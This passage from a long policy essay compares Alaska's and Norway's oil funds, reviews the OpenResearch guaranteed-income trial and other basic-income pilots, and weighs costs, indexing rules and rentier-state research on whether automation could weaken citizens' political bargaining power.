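If losses emptied the earnings reserve, the state would have to stop withdrawing money even though the principal still held tens of billions of dollars. APFC therefore wants to merge the two accounts and let the state withdraw a limited percentage of the total, which would extend constitutional protection to 95% of the fund. Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, Alaska's newly elected governor, also wants to amend the constitutional rules for the fund. Keithley objects that a merger alone would protect government spending, because the state could keep withdrawing money after bad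 years by spending principal it cannot touch now. He would accept a merger if the constitution also reserved half of each withdrawal for residents and set a tighter limit on state spending.

### Norway's fund without cheques

Norway also saves its oil money but pays no dividend. Its fund is worth around $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian, compared with about $124,000 per Alaskan in Alaska's fund.

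| | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| What goes in | At least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income | All the state's net income from oil and gas |
| What the fund owns | Shares, bonds, property and private companies | Mostly shares and bonds, all outside Norway |
| Yearly spending | About 5% of its average value | About 3% of its value, averaged over good and bad years |
| Who receives the money | The state budget and residents | The state budget |
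| What protects the capital | The constitution, for the principal | Ordinary law and agreement between the main parties |

Norway's parliament adopted a rule in 2001 that lets the government spend the fund's expected return after inflation, which politicians first put at 4% and lowered to 3% in 2017. The government can spend more in a recession and should spend less in a boom. The money covers the gap between the government's spending and its other revenue, so it pays for the same hospitals, pensions and schools as taxes do.

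Norway has followed this rule fairly well without putting it in the constitution, perhaps partly because it also kept its taxes. Norwegians pay income tax and a 25% value-added tax, and the fund covers only about a fifth to a quarter of the budget. A Norwegian government that wants to spend more can raise these taxes, whereas Alaska's legislators would first have to create such a tax.

Unlike services, cash reaches people who live far from a hospital, and they can decide how to use it. Comparing two countries with different tax systems shows that a limit on total withdrawals does not determine who gets the money, but it cannot show whether cash or services are safer in general. Alaska would need a second rule to divide the money, such as the fixed half that Keithley proposes. With a fixed share, the dividend and the budget would rise and fall together, and legislators could not enlarge one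 by shrinking the other. But the state would have less freedom in a crisis. If such a rule had existed in 2016, the state would have had to cover more of the shortfall through taxes, spending cuts or its reserves.

### If the fund owned AI companies

Oil prices collapse too, but Alaska has mostly removed that risk from its fund by investing royalties in other assets. Listed shares make up only about a third of the portfolio. A fund that held only shares in AI companies, as the Sanders bill proposes, would not have this protection.

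The usual way to steady the payments is to base them on the fund's average value over several years, but this could make the damage from a crash worse. Suppose a fund has been worth 100 for years and pays out 5% of its average value over the last five years. Its shares then fall by 80% and never recover. If the fund sells shares to make the payments, and there are no other gains or losses, the next five payments are 4.2, 3.4, 2.5, 1.6 and 0.7. The payments fall gradually, which helps the people who receive them, but the fund shrinks from 20 to 7.7. Paying 5% of the current value instead would cut the first payment to 1.0 and leave 15.5 after five payments. Averaging works well when prices recover, but nobody can be sure during a crash whether they will.

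A fund could limit the damage by gradually selling AI shares and buying others. If AI companies made up a tenth of its assets, it would lose only 8% of its value in the same crash. But selling the shares would leave it with fewer votes in the AI companies.

If AI companies grow rich by replacing workers, their shares gain value just as wages fall, which makes them a kind of insurance for people who live from wages. Selling those shares to buy a mixed portfolio like Alaska's would reduce this insurance. But the insurance fails if competition makes AI cheap, unless the fund also owns shares in the firms that use AI, as the fund OpenAI proposed would, and those firms keep their savings as profit.

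## The OpenResearch cash trial

Alaska's dividend is too small to show how people would behave if a monthly payment covered a large part of their living costs. OpenResearch, a non-profit, tested a payment that size. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 Americans on low incomes received $1,000 a month with no conditions. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the almost $40 million paid out, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads extensive basic income study*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has often argued that people may need some form of basic income if AI takes over their work. Research grants, some from the US government, paid for the trial's design and analysis.

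### Who took part

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, last revised January 2026) reports the trial's effects on work. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in 19 counties in northern Illinois and north central Texas. Their 2019 household incomes were at most three times the federal poverty line and averaged $29,900, so the payment raised the average by about 40%.

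Vivalt and colleagues explain that most participants had answered a letter offering "$50 or more" a month, so they did not sign up expecting $1,000. The organisers chose 3,000 applicants at random, within quotas for income and ethnicity, and paid them all $50 a month while enrolment continued. They then picked 1,000 at random for the larger payment. The other 2,000 kept receiving $50, which gave them a reason to keep answering surveys. Near the end, 96% of participants still did so. The trial left out anyone whose household received federal disability benefits or lived in subsidised housing, because the money might have made them lose that help. The results therefore provide little evidence about disabled people who depend on the state.

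### Work and earnings

The table compares recipients with the control group, giving most weight to the later part of the trial. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Control group | Effect of the payment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| In work, surveys and employers' records combined | 63% | −4.1 points | −7.4 to −0.8 |
| In work, surveys only | 74% | −2.3 points | −4.7 to +0.1 |
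| In work, employers' records only | 61% | −6.6 points | −10.5 to −2.7 |
| Hours worked a week | 30.3 | −1.3 | −2.5 to −0.1 |
| Hours a week, participant and partner | 40.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 to −1.0 |
| Wages a year | $22,000 | −$1,600 | −$3,400 to +$200 |
| Reported spending a month | $4,169 | +$284 | +$188 to +$380 |

The payment almost certainly reduced work, but by how much is uncertain. The first version of the paper, in 2024, estimated that employment fell by 2.0 percentage points, and the current estimate is twice that. Employers' records show a larger fall than the surveys do, but those records omit self-employment and gig work, and the researchers could match only about two-thirds of participants to them.

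Few people stopped working altogether. As the pandemic ended, employment rose from 58% to 72% among recipients and from 59% to 74% in the control group, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. The difference between the groups came mostly from people who left their main job or took longer to find work. A typical spell without work lasted 7.8 months in the control group and 0.8 months longer among recipients.

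Households earned about 28 cents less for each extra dollar they received, including 16 cents less from the participant's own income. They reported spending only 30 cents more. As far as the researchers could tell, households did not save the rest, so the surveys probably missed a lot of spending. Vivalt and colleagues' corrected figures imply that households spent 59 to 75 cents of each dollar on goods and services. They spent the largest part on everyday costs such as food, transport and clothes.

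The reduction in work was larger among people in their twenties, people without a degree and people who started above the poverty line. It was also larger in Texas and among people without children. Texas had faster job growth than Illinois, so people there may have felt safer leaving a job, but it also had lower living costs and less generous public benefits. Vivalt and colleagues did not design the trial to separate these explanations.

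### Time, health and better jobs

Participants recorded how they spent their days in a phone app. Recipients worked about 1.4 fewer hours a week and used the time mainly for leisure and travel other than commuting. They did not spend noticeably more time on child care, exercise or study.

Supporters of cash payments often hope that people will hold out for a better job, retrain or start a business. In the trial, recipients were more likely to look for work but sent fewer applications, and the jobs they found were no better. The data rule out an average pay gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Recipients were also more likely to have an idea for a business, but not clearly more likely to start one. Younger recipients may have studied a little more, but that result could be due to chance.

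Recipients were happier, less stressed and less likely to run short of food in the first year, but these gains had faded by the second. Physical health did not improve, including on measures from blood tests. Recipients were more likely to report a disability, perhaps because they saw doctors more often, but this difference had also faded by the last survey.

Before the results came out, 43 economists affiliated with the NBER predicted some of them. Their average predictions were close for employment and hours but too high for wages and education.

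In employers' records, the employment gap narrowed after the payments ended and was no longer statistically significant. In *Supplemental Analysis Plan for Post-Transfer Outcomes*, Bartik, Broockman and colleagues set out how they will study what happened to participants afterwards.

### Why other trials found less

At least 122 guaranteed-income pilots ran in the United States between 2017 and 2025. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) reports that payments raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the 30 randomised pilots with published employment results. Most pilots were too small to detect an effect of a few points, so this average does not necessarily contradict the OpenResearch result. In a pilot with 150 people receiving money, 150 not receiving it, and 60% of each group working, the margin of error is about 11 percentage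 points either way. Many pilots also paid less than the OpenResearch trial or paid for a shorter time.

The closest match in amount is a programme in Alameda, California, which paid 150 people $1,000 a month for two years. The evaluation, *Rise Up Alameda Guaranteed Income Study* (2026), found that recipients worked about as many hours a week as the control group, but fewer worked full time and more worked part time.

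The best-known trials abroad also found little or no reduction in work.

| Trial | Who received the money | Payment | Result for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenResearch, 2020–23 | 1,000 adults on low incomes | $1,000 a month for 3 years | Employment down 4.1 points |
| Finland, 2017–18 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years | No clear change in the first year, about six more days of work in the second |
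| Germany, 2021–24 | Just over 100 people living alone | €1,200 a month for 3 years | No clear change |
| Kenya, since 2018 | Every adult in 44 villages | About $22 a month for 12 years | Less work for wages, more self-employment, similar total |

Growiec and colleagues cite the Finnish and German trials as evidence that a basic income does little to discourage work. But the Finnish payment replaced an unemployment benefit of about the same size, so recipients were better off only if they found a job, because they could then keep the payment. That should have encouraged work, whereas the American payment came on top of whatever people already had. The Finnish government also tightened the rules for unemployed people in the second year, which makes the six extra days hard to interpret.

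The German recipients were middle earners, most of them in steady jobs, and they saved much of the money. People with careers to protect may be less willing to quit for three years than people in low-paid jobs. The group was also very small. If nine in ten people work, a simple comparison of this size has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the German result is compatible with the American one.

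In Kenya, $22 a month is a large sum for a poor household, and many villagers lacked the money to buy stock or animals. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that recipients moved from casual wage work into their own businesses. A lack of start-up money seems to have held back far fewer of the Americans. The Kenyans also knew the payments would last twelve years, and people who expected only two years of payments started fewer businesses.

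Population and design therefore explain more of the differences than the amount does. The OpenResearch trial is the best evidence available on low-paid adults in a rich country who receive a large payment on top of their other income, and even in that trial about 95% of the work continued.

### Paying everyone for life

The trial shows what happens when only a few people in an area receive money. A thousand recipients spread over 19 counties could not affect rents or wages. If everyone received $1,000 a month, tenants would have more money to compete for the same flats, and landlords would take part of it through higher rents wherever builders could not add homes. Employers might have to raise pay for unpleasant jobs, which would help workers but also raise prices.

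Kenya's trial can measure some of these effects because whole villages received the money. An earlier Kenyan study by Dennis Egger and colleagues examined one-off grants worth about 15% of the local economy and found that prices rose by only 0.1%. But those villages had idle workers and shops that could serve more customers. The money also came from foreign donors, so villagers paid no tax to fund it.

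A three-year trial is a poor test of how people would respond to a lifetime payment. For a 30-year-old, the extra $950 a month is worth about $32,000 if it lasts three years and $290,000 if it lasts fifty, at an interest rate of 3%. Standard theory predicts that someone given the three-year payment would save about 90% of it and hardly change her behaviour. The participants instead spent nearly all of it as it came, which suggests that people might respond to a permanent payment much as they did to the temporary one. But a permanent payment would also let people choose a different career or never start one, which few would do for three years of money. Attitudes to work might change too, since it is easier to stop working when friends have stopped.

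A trial also cannot test whether public payments would keep their political support. Its participants had a promise from a charity, while recipients of a public payment would depend on each new legislature, as Alaskans do. South Dakota, Idaho, Iowa and Arkansas have already barred their local governments from running guaranteed-income programmes, according to Common Good's *8-year study on guaranteed income programs publishes findings*.

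### When less work is a loss

Suppose a worker produces $20 an hour, pays $3 of it in tax and takes home $17. With a basic income, she values an hour at home at $18, so she works one hour less. Output falls by $20 but she gains time worth $18, a net loss to society of $2. The treasury loses $3 and she gains $1, leaving aside anything else she valued about the job. In the trial, the lost tax was about 4 cents for each dollar paid out, because the participants earned little and paid low tax rates.

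Under full automation, an hour of her work might add only $1 to output. If she stayed at home, society would lose $1 of goods and gain time worth $18. A basic income that led her to quit would then do no harm, and public funds would no longer depend on her wage.

While machines do most tasks but still need people for some, pay for the remaining work may rise, because everything else depends on it. If a nurse who produces $80 an hour and pays $20 of it in tax cuts her hours, the treasury loses $20 for each hour, far more than it would lose from a low-paid worker. A large basic income could therefore cause the greatest losses from reduced work shortly before automation made those losses small.

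### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has about 270 million adults. Paying each of them $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion, or about a tenth of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office projected federal revenue of about $5.6 trillion for the 2026 fiscal year, so the payment would use nearly three-fifths of it.

This gross cost overstates how much money would change hands, because most people would pay back part of their payment in tax. Suppose adults have $20 trillion of taxable income, divided among five groups of 54 million people, as in the table. A flat tax of 16.2% would cover the whole cost.

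| Income per adult | New tax | Basic income | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $1,600 | $12,000 | +$10,400 |
| $30,000 | $4,900 | $12,000 | +$7,100 |
| $50,000 | $8,100 | $12,000 | +$3,900 |
| $80,000 | $13,000 | $12,000 | −$1,000 |
| $200,000 | $32,400 | $12,000 | −$20,400 |

The two richest groups would pay $1.16 trillion more than they received, and this is the program's net cost. The figure is based on illustrative incomes and would change if the tax were more progressive. If everyone cut back on work as much as the trial's participants did, the treasury would lose another $130 billion. The new tax would also take 16 cents of each extra dollar earned, and the trial provides no evidence on how people would respond to the tax.

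Abolishing other benefits would not save much. Food stamps, the earned income tax credit and federal payments to poor elderly and disabled people together cost well under $300 billion a year. The people who rely on these programs would also lose part of what they gained from the basic income.

### Tying the payment to output or to capital

A basic income fixed in dollars would become trivial in a fast-growing economy. Growiec and colleagues consider making it grow by tying it to either total output or capital. Suppose output is 100, capital earns 40 of it, and the state pays out 10, funded by a 25% tax on capital income. If output then triples to 300 and capital's share rises to 80%, capital earns 240.

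| Rule | Payment after growth | Part of output | Tax on capital income needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | 10 | 3% | 4% |
| 10% of output | 30 | 10% | 12.5% |
| 25% of capital income | 60 | 20% | 25% |

If the payment follows output, people keep the same share of a larger economy, and the tax rate on capital can fall by half. Investors then have more reason to build machines, but recipients get none of the income that has shifted from wages to capital. If the payment follows capital income, the tax rate stays at 25% and the payment grows fastest when wages matter least. Korinek and Juelfs would tie a basic income to non-labour income for the same reason.

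In Growiec and colleagues' equations, tying the payment to output works like an equal cut in the tax rates on capital, labour and AI, because the population gets back part of any increase in income. Tying it to the amount of capital works like a cut in the capital tax only. This holds for the population as a whole, but a single investor would get back almost nothing from the larger payments her own machines made possible, so the tax rate still matters most to her.

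Owners of capital would have reason to lobby for a payment that grew more slowly than their profits. Growiec and colleagues therefore expect that giving everyone a share of the capital itself would work better. Such a share grows with the economy without having to be indexed, but they would not let people sell it, since ownership could then become concentrated again. They also discuss auctioning permits to build robots and AI computers and dividing the proceeds among citizens. A charge is harder to evade when it comes before the machine exists. But if the state sold each permit only once, the payments would shrink when building slowed, even though existing machines kept running.

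### Targeted benefits and public services

A targeted benefit is much cheaper than a basic income. Suppose the state pays $12,000 to people with no income and withdraws 50 cents for every dollar they earn. In the five-group example, only the poorest group would receive anything, $7,000 each, at a cost of $378 billion. But people in that group would keep less than half of any extra dollar they earned, compared with 84 cents under the basic income. Officials would also have to check incomes, and some people who qualified would never apply.

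The United States already has a targeted benefit that rewards work, the earned income tax credit. A trial of a similar credit in New York raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points, and one in Atlanta found a smaller effect that could be due to chance. Such credits suit an economy with jobs, but they pay nothing to people who cannot find work. A benefit withdrawn as people earn more discourages work today, but this would stop mattering once few people earned wages.

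Public services are better than cash at covering needs that differ greatly between people. A state with $120,000 can give ten families $12,000 each. If one of them then needs treatment that costs $60,000, the $12,000 covers a fifth of the bill. The state could instead pay for the treatment and give each family $6,000. Cash is better for needs that families can judge for themselves, such as whether to repair a car or move house.

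Elizabeth Rhodes, who directed the OpenResearch trial, calls cash "an imprecise instrument" for changing the same outcome for everybody. The trial's health results support her view, as do those of a programme in Ann Arbor, Michigan, that paid $528 a month. After a year, its recipients were no more secure in food, housing or utilities than people without the payment, according to Michigan Advance's *Ann Arbor guaranteed income program eased strain* (2026). A government that mainly wants healthier people should probably spend the money on health care. If it wants to replace lost wages, cash does that directly, and how people spend it matters less.

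## Oil states that do not depend on their workers

People who live on a basic income depend on the government that pays it, but that government may no longer need their work or taxes. This is the hardest objection to treating automation as a problem of governance. If governments share income mainly because they need their citizens, machines that replace workers would also weaken the institutions meant to support those workers. Governments funded by oil have needed their citizens less for decades, and political scientists have long debated how this affects political rights.

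### Why governments bargain with their citizens

The argument has five steps:

1. A government needs money, and it needs people to staff its offices and its army.
2. If it gets these from its citizens, they can refuse to pay, work or fight.
3. To keep their cooperation, rulers give them something in return, such as a vote, schools or pensions.
4. Rulers with another source of income have less reason to do so.
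5. If AI produces most income and does the work of officials and soldiers, every government will be in that position.

The usual evidence for the third step is that people in early modern England and France demanded representation when their monarchs tried to raise taxes. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2001) sets out this history but also cites John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the Middle East had caused revolts without creating much pressure for democracy. People whose ruler needs them have something to bargain with, but they still have to organise, and the ruler has to prefer a concession to force.

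### Kuwait and Saudi Arabia

A rentier state gets much of its revenue from economic rents paid by foreigners, usually for oil. According to Ross, fuel exports were worth 46% of Kuwait's GDP and 34% of Saudi Arabia's in 1995. Oil still supplies about nine-tenths of the Kuwaiti government's revenue, and it supplied about 60% of the Saudi government's in 2024. Neither country taxes its citizens' wages, though Saudi Arabia has had a 15% value-added tax since 2020.

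Both governments share the money with their citizens. Most employed Kuwaitis work for the state, and Kuwaitis get free health care and education, cheap fuel and help with housing. Saudi citizens have similar benefits, although their government now pushes them toward private employers. When protests spread through the Arab world in early 2011, the Saudi king announced about $130 billion of new spending. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, then worth about $3,500, officially to mark national anniversaries.

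Political rights differ more than the sources of revenue do. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament. Kuwait has had one for most of the time since 1963, and its members could question ministers and force them out. But in May 2024 the emir dissolved the parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil had made Kuwait's rulers less accountable to the merchant families.

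These states depend mostly on foreign workers. Migrants make up about two-thirds of Kuwait's population and two-fifths of Saudi Arabia's, and they do most of the work in private companies. They cannot vote and have almost no prospect of citizenship. Their right to stay has traditionally depended on their employer, though Saudi Arabia has loosened that rule. Employers can replace migrants who complain, so migrants gain little power from their work. Their labour does not guarantee them a share of the income, while citizens receive a large income even though the economy hardly needs them to work.

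Citizens' benefits depend on their citizenship, which the ruler controls. Since 2024, Kuwait's government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people.

Irwin and colleagues, who propose a token tax, go too far when they write that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a more careful comparison, by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received a little over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers build welfare states when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan was fighting an insurgency when he came to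 power.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross tested the idea on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated how the score depended on conditions five years earlier. In simplified form, his main result is

D = 0.25 D₋₅ − 0.035 × oil + 0.92 × ln(income) + other factors,

where D₋₅ is the score five years before, oil is fuel exports as a percentage of GDP, and income is per person. The other factors include religion and membership of the OECD. Exports on Kuwait's scale lower the score by 1.6 points. Doubling a country's income raises it by about 0.64 points, and fuel exports worth 18% of GDP are enough to cancel that gain.

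Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and buy support, they can pay for larger security forces, and their countries can grow rich without the education and skilled work that help people organise. AI might have the first two effects. The third is less certain, since a highly automated country could still have an educated population.

A weakness of this result is that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways that the equation leaves out. For example, a country with a long history of weak government might fail to develop other industries and also remain autocratic, which would make it look as though oil had prevented democracy. One solution is to compare each country only with itself at other times. Ross reported in a footnote that when he did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

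Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, made such comparisons with data going back as far as 1800 and found no tendency for resource wealth to keep countries autocratic (the "resource curse"). They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on resources had benefited or been unaffected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran Haber and Menaldo's analysis with the same data and found that oil's effect on democracy depended on the period. Until the 1970s, oil had no clear effect. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Many oil producers had also become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but they had fallen behind other countries.

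Andersen and Ross attribute the change to who received the money. A handful of Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries until governments nationalised the industry, mainly in the 1970s. If this explanation is right, oil does little harm to democracy until the ruler controls the income from it. That fits the bargaining argument well, but other things also changed around 1980, and a break in the data is not enough to separate all their effects from that of nationalisation.

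Evidence from countries with declining oil production supports the same conclusion. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries past their peak in production. Ten years after the peak, 33 were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen about 9 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the trend among oil producers. Government revenue fell and protests for democracy increased, as one would expect if rulers had less money to buy support. But these countries were still much less democratic than those without oil.

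Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson see no consensus that a curse exists, but substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. In *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), they looked for a curse in Guyana, where ExxonMobil found oil in 2015. Guyana's government refused for five months to accept its election defeat in 2020, when oil revenue had barely begun, which they blame on ethnic division and winner-take-all elections. Together, the studies suggest that oil money helps autocrats stay in power more than it turns democracies into autocracies.

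### Why Norway fits neither story

Norway shows that oil does not always make governments ignore their people. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service, working courts and a critical press. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that countries without this history could copy Norway's success.

Norway has good institutions, but it has also never stopped needing its workers, so its example does not show that good institutions are enough. Drago and Laine put oil at about 30% of its state revenue, and much of the rest comes from taxes on what Norwegians earn and spend. The government saves most of the oil money in its fund, so the budget still depends on taxpayers. Unions were strong when the oil arrived and remain so. Norway shows that a democracy can share a great deal of oil money well while its people keep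 their bargaining power. It provides no evidence about a democracy whose people have lost that power, and no such country has ever existed.

### The intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment

Drago and Laine expect AI to give every government the incentives of an oil state, a problem they call the intelligence curse. Education is one of their examples. Suppose a year of school costs the state $10,000 and adds $50,000 to a pupil's lifetime earnings. If the government taxes wages at 30%, it gets back $15,000, so the school pays for itself. If AI reduces the gain in earnings to $5,000, the government gets back only $1,500. It may still pay for the school because voters want it or because education is good for the child, but it no longer has a financial reason to.

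They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, because AI does not run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials that oil rulers still depend on. They suggest watching the sources of state revenue as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022.

This creates a difficulty for taxes on AI and for public funds that own AI companies. The better they work, the more income the government gets from sources other than its citizens. Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax, which people would pay whenever they bought something, would have the same problem if the money they spent came from the government. Refusing to spend it would not threaten the budget, because the government could stop the payments and would then need less tax revenue.

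*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond money. It distinguishes people's open influence on a state, such as voting, from the influence they have because the state cannot run without them. A police officer can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can decline to enforce an absurd rule. If governments replaced them with obedient machines, elections might continue but have less effect on what the state did. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each government would automate to save money or to keep up with rival states.

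The oil states support only part of the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe. No ruler has yet had an automated army, so nobody knows how much protection human soldiers provide, though they have often obeyed orders to shoot.

Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, raise a similar worry without the comparison to oil. They argue that inequality gives the rich more political influence and makes everyone else more discontented, which weakens democracy, and that a weaker democracy does less to reduce inequality. An economic shock such as mass job loss could speed up this cycle. They propose remedies including unions, limits on the influence of money in politics, and AI that helps workers. The billionaires' campaign against California's wealth tax is an example of the political influence of the rich.

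### Redistribution or repression

Owners of capital can either share income with workers who might revolt or pay for force against them. *Automation and Repression* (Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr, 2026) models this choice for a state that acts only for the owners. Each worker decides whether to join a revolt without knowing exactly how strong the regime is, and the revolt succeeds if enough others join. Automation lowers labour's share of income and makes revolt more attractive.

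In the model, the army and police needed for repression cost a fixed share of output, while the cost of keeping workers content rises with capital's share of income. Suppose repression costs 12% of output, while enough public spending to prevent a revolt costs 4% when capital earns 40% of income, 10% when it earns 60%, and 20% when it earns 80%. The owners would share income in the first two cases and use force in the third. In the full model, a state can therefore start with redistribution and switch to repression as machines accumulate. If the country begins as a democracy, the owners become more willing to support a coup.

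A stronger threat of revolt also favours repression in this model, because small concessions are enough only when the threat is weak. That seems to conflict with Eibl and Hertog's account of Oman, where danger led the ruler to spend more on his people. Both responses have occurred. Acemoglu and colleagues note that Mexico's government used force when miners feared for their jobs, while American authorities found new ways to compensate striking coal miners in 1902 and 1943.

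Most of the model's results assume that the owners already control the state, so the model does not show that democracies will end this way. But it also assumes that the cost of repression stays constant. The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* predicts that drones and automated surveillance will make repression cheaper, which would make the switch happen sooner. It also points out that a general strike would hardly matter to owners whose machines kept running.

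### Can rights outlast the power that won them?

*AI and the Transition Paradox*, an essay by Aksel Braanen Sterri on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that finding a replacement for wages, such as a basic income, is easier than getting a government to introduce it. Sterri's reason is that workers won most welfare states through strikes and political struggle, and that pressure weakens with each worker AI replaces. He contrasts this with the psychologist Steven Pinker's view that countries spend more on education, health and social insurance as they get richer because voters want these things. Both views are consistent with the past, when people grew richer and had bargaining power at the same time, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen if a country grew richer while its people lost that power.

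The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, takes a middle position. He thinks institutions would keep working for some time after full automation, because officials would follow existing laws and most people would still consider them fair. He expects the institutions to decay later. People support welfare partly because they can imagine needing it themselves, and the owners of an automated economy would never expect to need it. Even small payments might be cut, since the United States cut its foreign aid although it cost little. The losers would be unable to reverse the decay by the time it was obvious.

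Retired people are good evidence for the optimistic side. They do not work and could not strike, yet they have kept their pensions in most rich democracies for generations. They vote in large numbers, and courts enforce many of their claims. But, as in Leicht's point about shared risk, workers pay for those pensions and expect to draw one themselves, so retired people have allies who still have bargaining power. Pensions therefore show that a minority can keep its income without working, but they do not show that a majority could.

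Property might last longer than a benefit, because a government can reduce a payment in one budget but would have to go to court against millions of owners to take shares they hold in their own names. This is a reason to prefer Meade's kind of ownership to a common fund. Leicht doubts that it changes much, because a state that no longer needed its citizens could take their property too. Courts and property titles seem more likely to slow a determined government than to stop it. Alaska's constitution has protected the principal of the state's oil fund for fifty years, but Kuwait's emir suspended parts of his country's constitution by decree.

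### When to fix the rights in law

If workers lose their bargaining power before the institutions disappear, the best time to create a right to income is while most people still work. Irwin and colleagues make this case for their token tax, arguing that governments should pass it before losing the incentive to do so. Sterri notes that governments did little to tax capital and land even when unions were at their strongest, so waiting until unions are weaker looks unwise.

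Acting early has drawbacks, however. While the economy still needs investment and workers, a heavy tax on capital can lower wages, and a large basic income can lead people to work less. If AI then replaced fewer people than expected, the country would have accepted these drawbacks for protection it turned out not to need.

These drawbacks are worse if the right is hard to repeal. A law that a simple majority can change offers little protection against a future majority or a powerful lobby. A constitutional right protects people better, but mistakes in it are harder to correct. Norway could easily tighten its spending rule because the rule was not in the constitution. If Alaska's old dividend formula had been in its constitution, the state could not have cut the dividend when oil revenue fell.

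One way to limit the damage is to write into the constitution a payment like the one Korinek and Juelfs propose, which would start small and grow if labour's share fell. Even a small payment would help protect the right, because people defend money they already receive. If nothing were paid until labour's share fell, few people would defend the right when owners tried to repeal it before then.

Owners can also use constitutions, and they still have their bargaining power. Several billionaires backed Proposition 42, California's ban on new taxes on personal financial assets. The ban will still block such taxes if AI replaces many workers.

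The objection also gives labour policy a purpose apart from wages. Steering AI toward tools that need skilled people, as Acemoglu recommends, would preserve their ability to strike. Leicht would support human roles where people still add something, and slow automation if it got ahead of the institutions meant to handle it. Jobs that exist only to distribute income would not give workers the same leverage. If the state pays $70,000 for child care that a machine could provide for $10,000, a strike by the carers would annoy families who prefer a person, but the treasury would save $60,000 for each job that machines took over.
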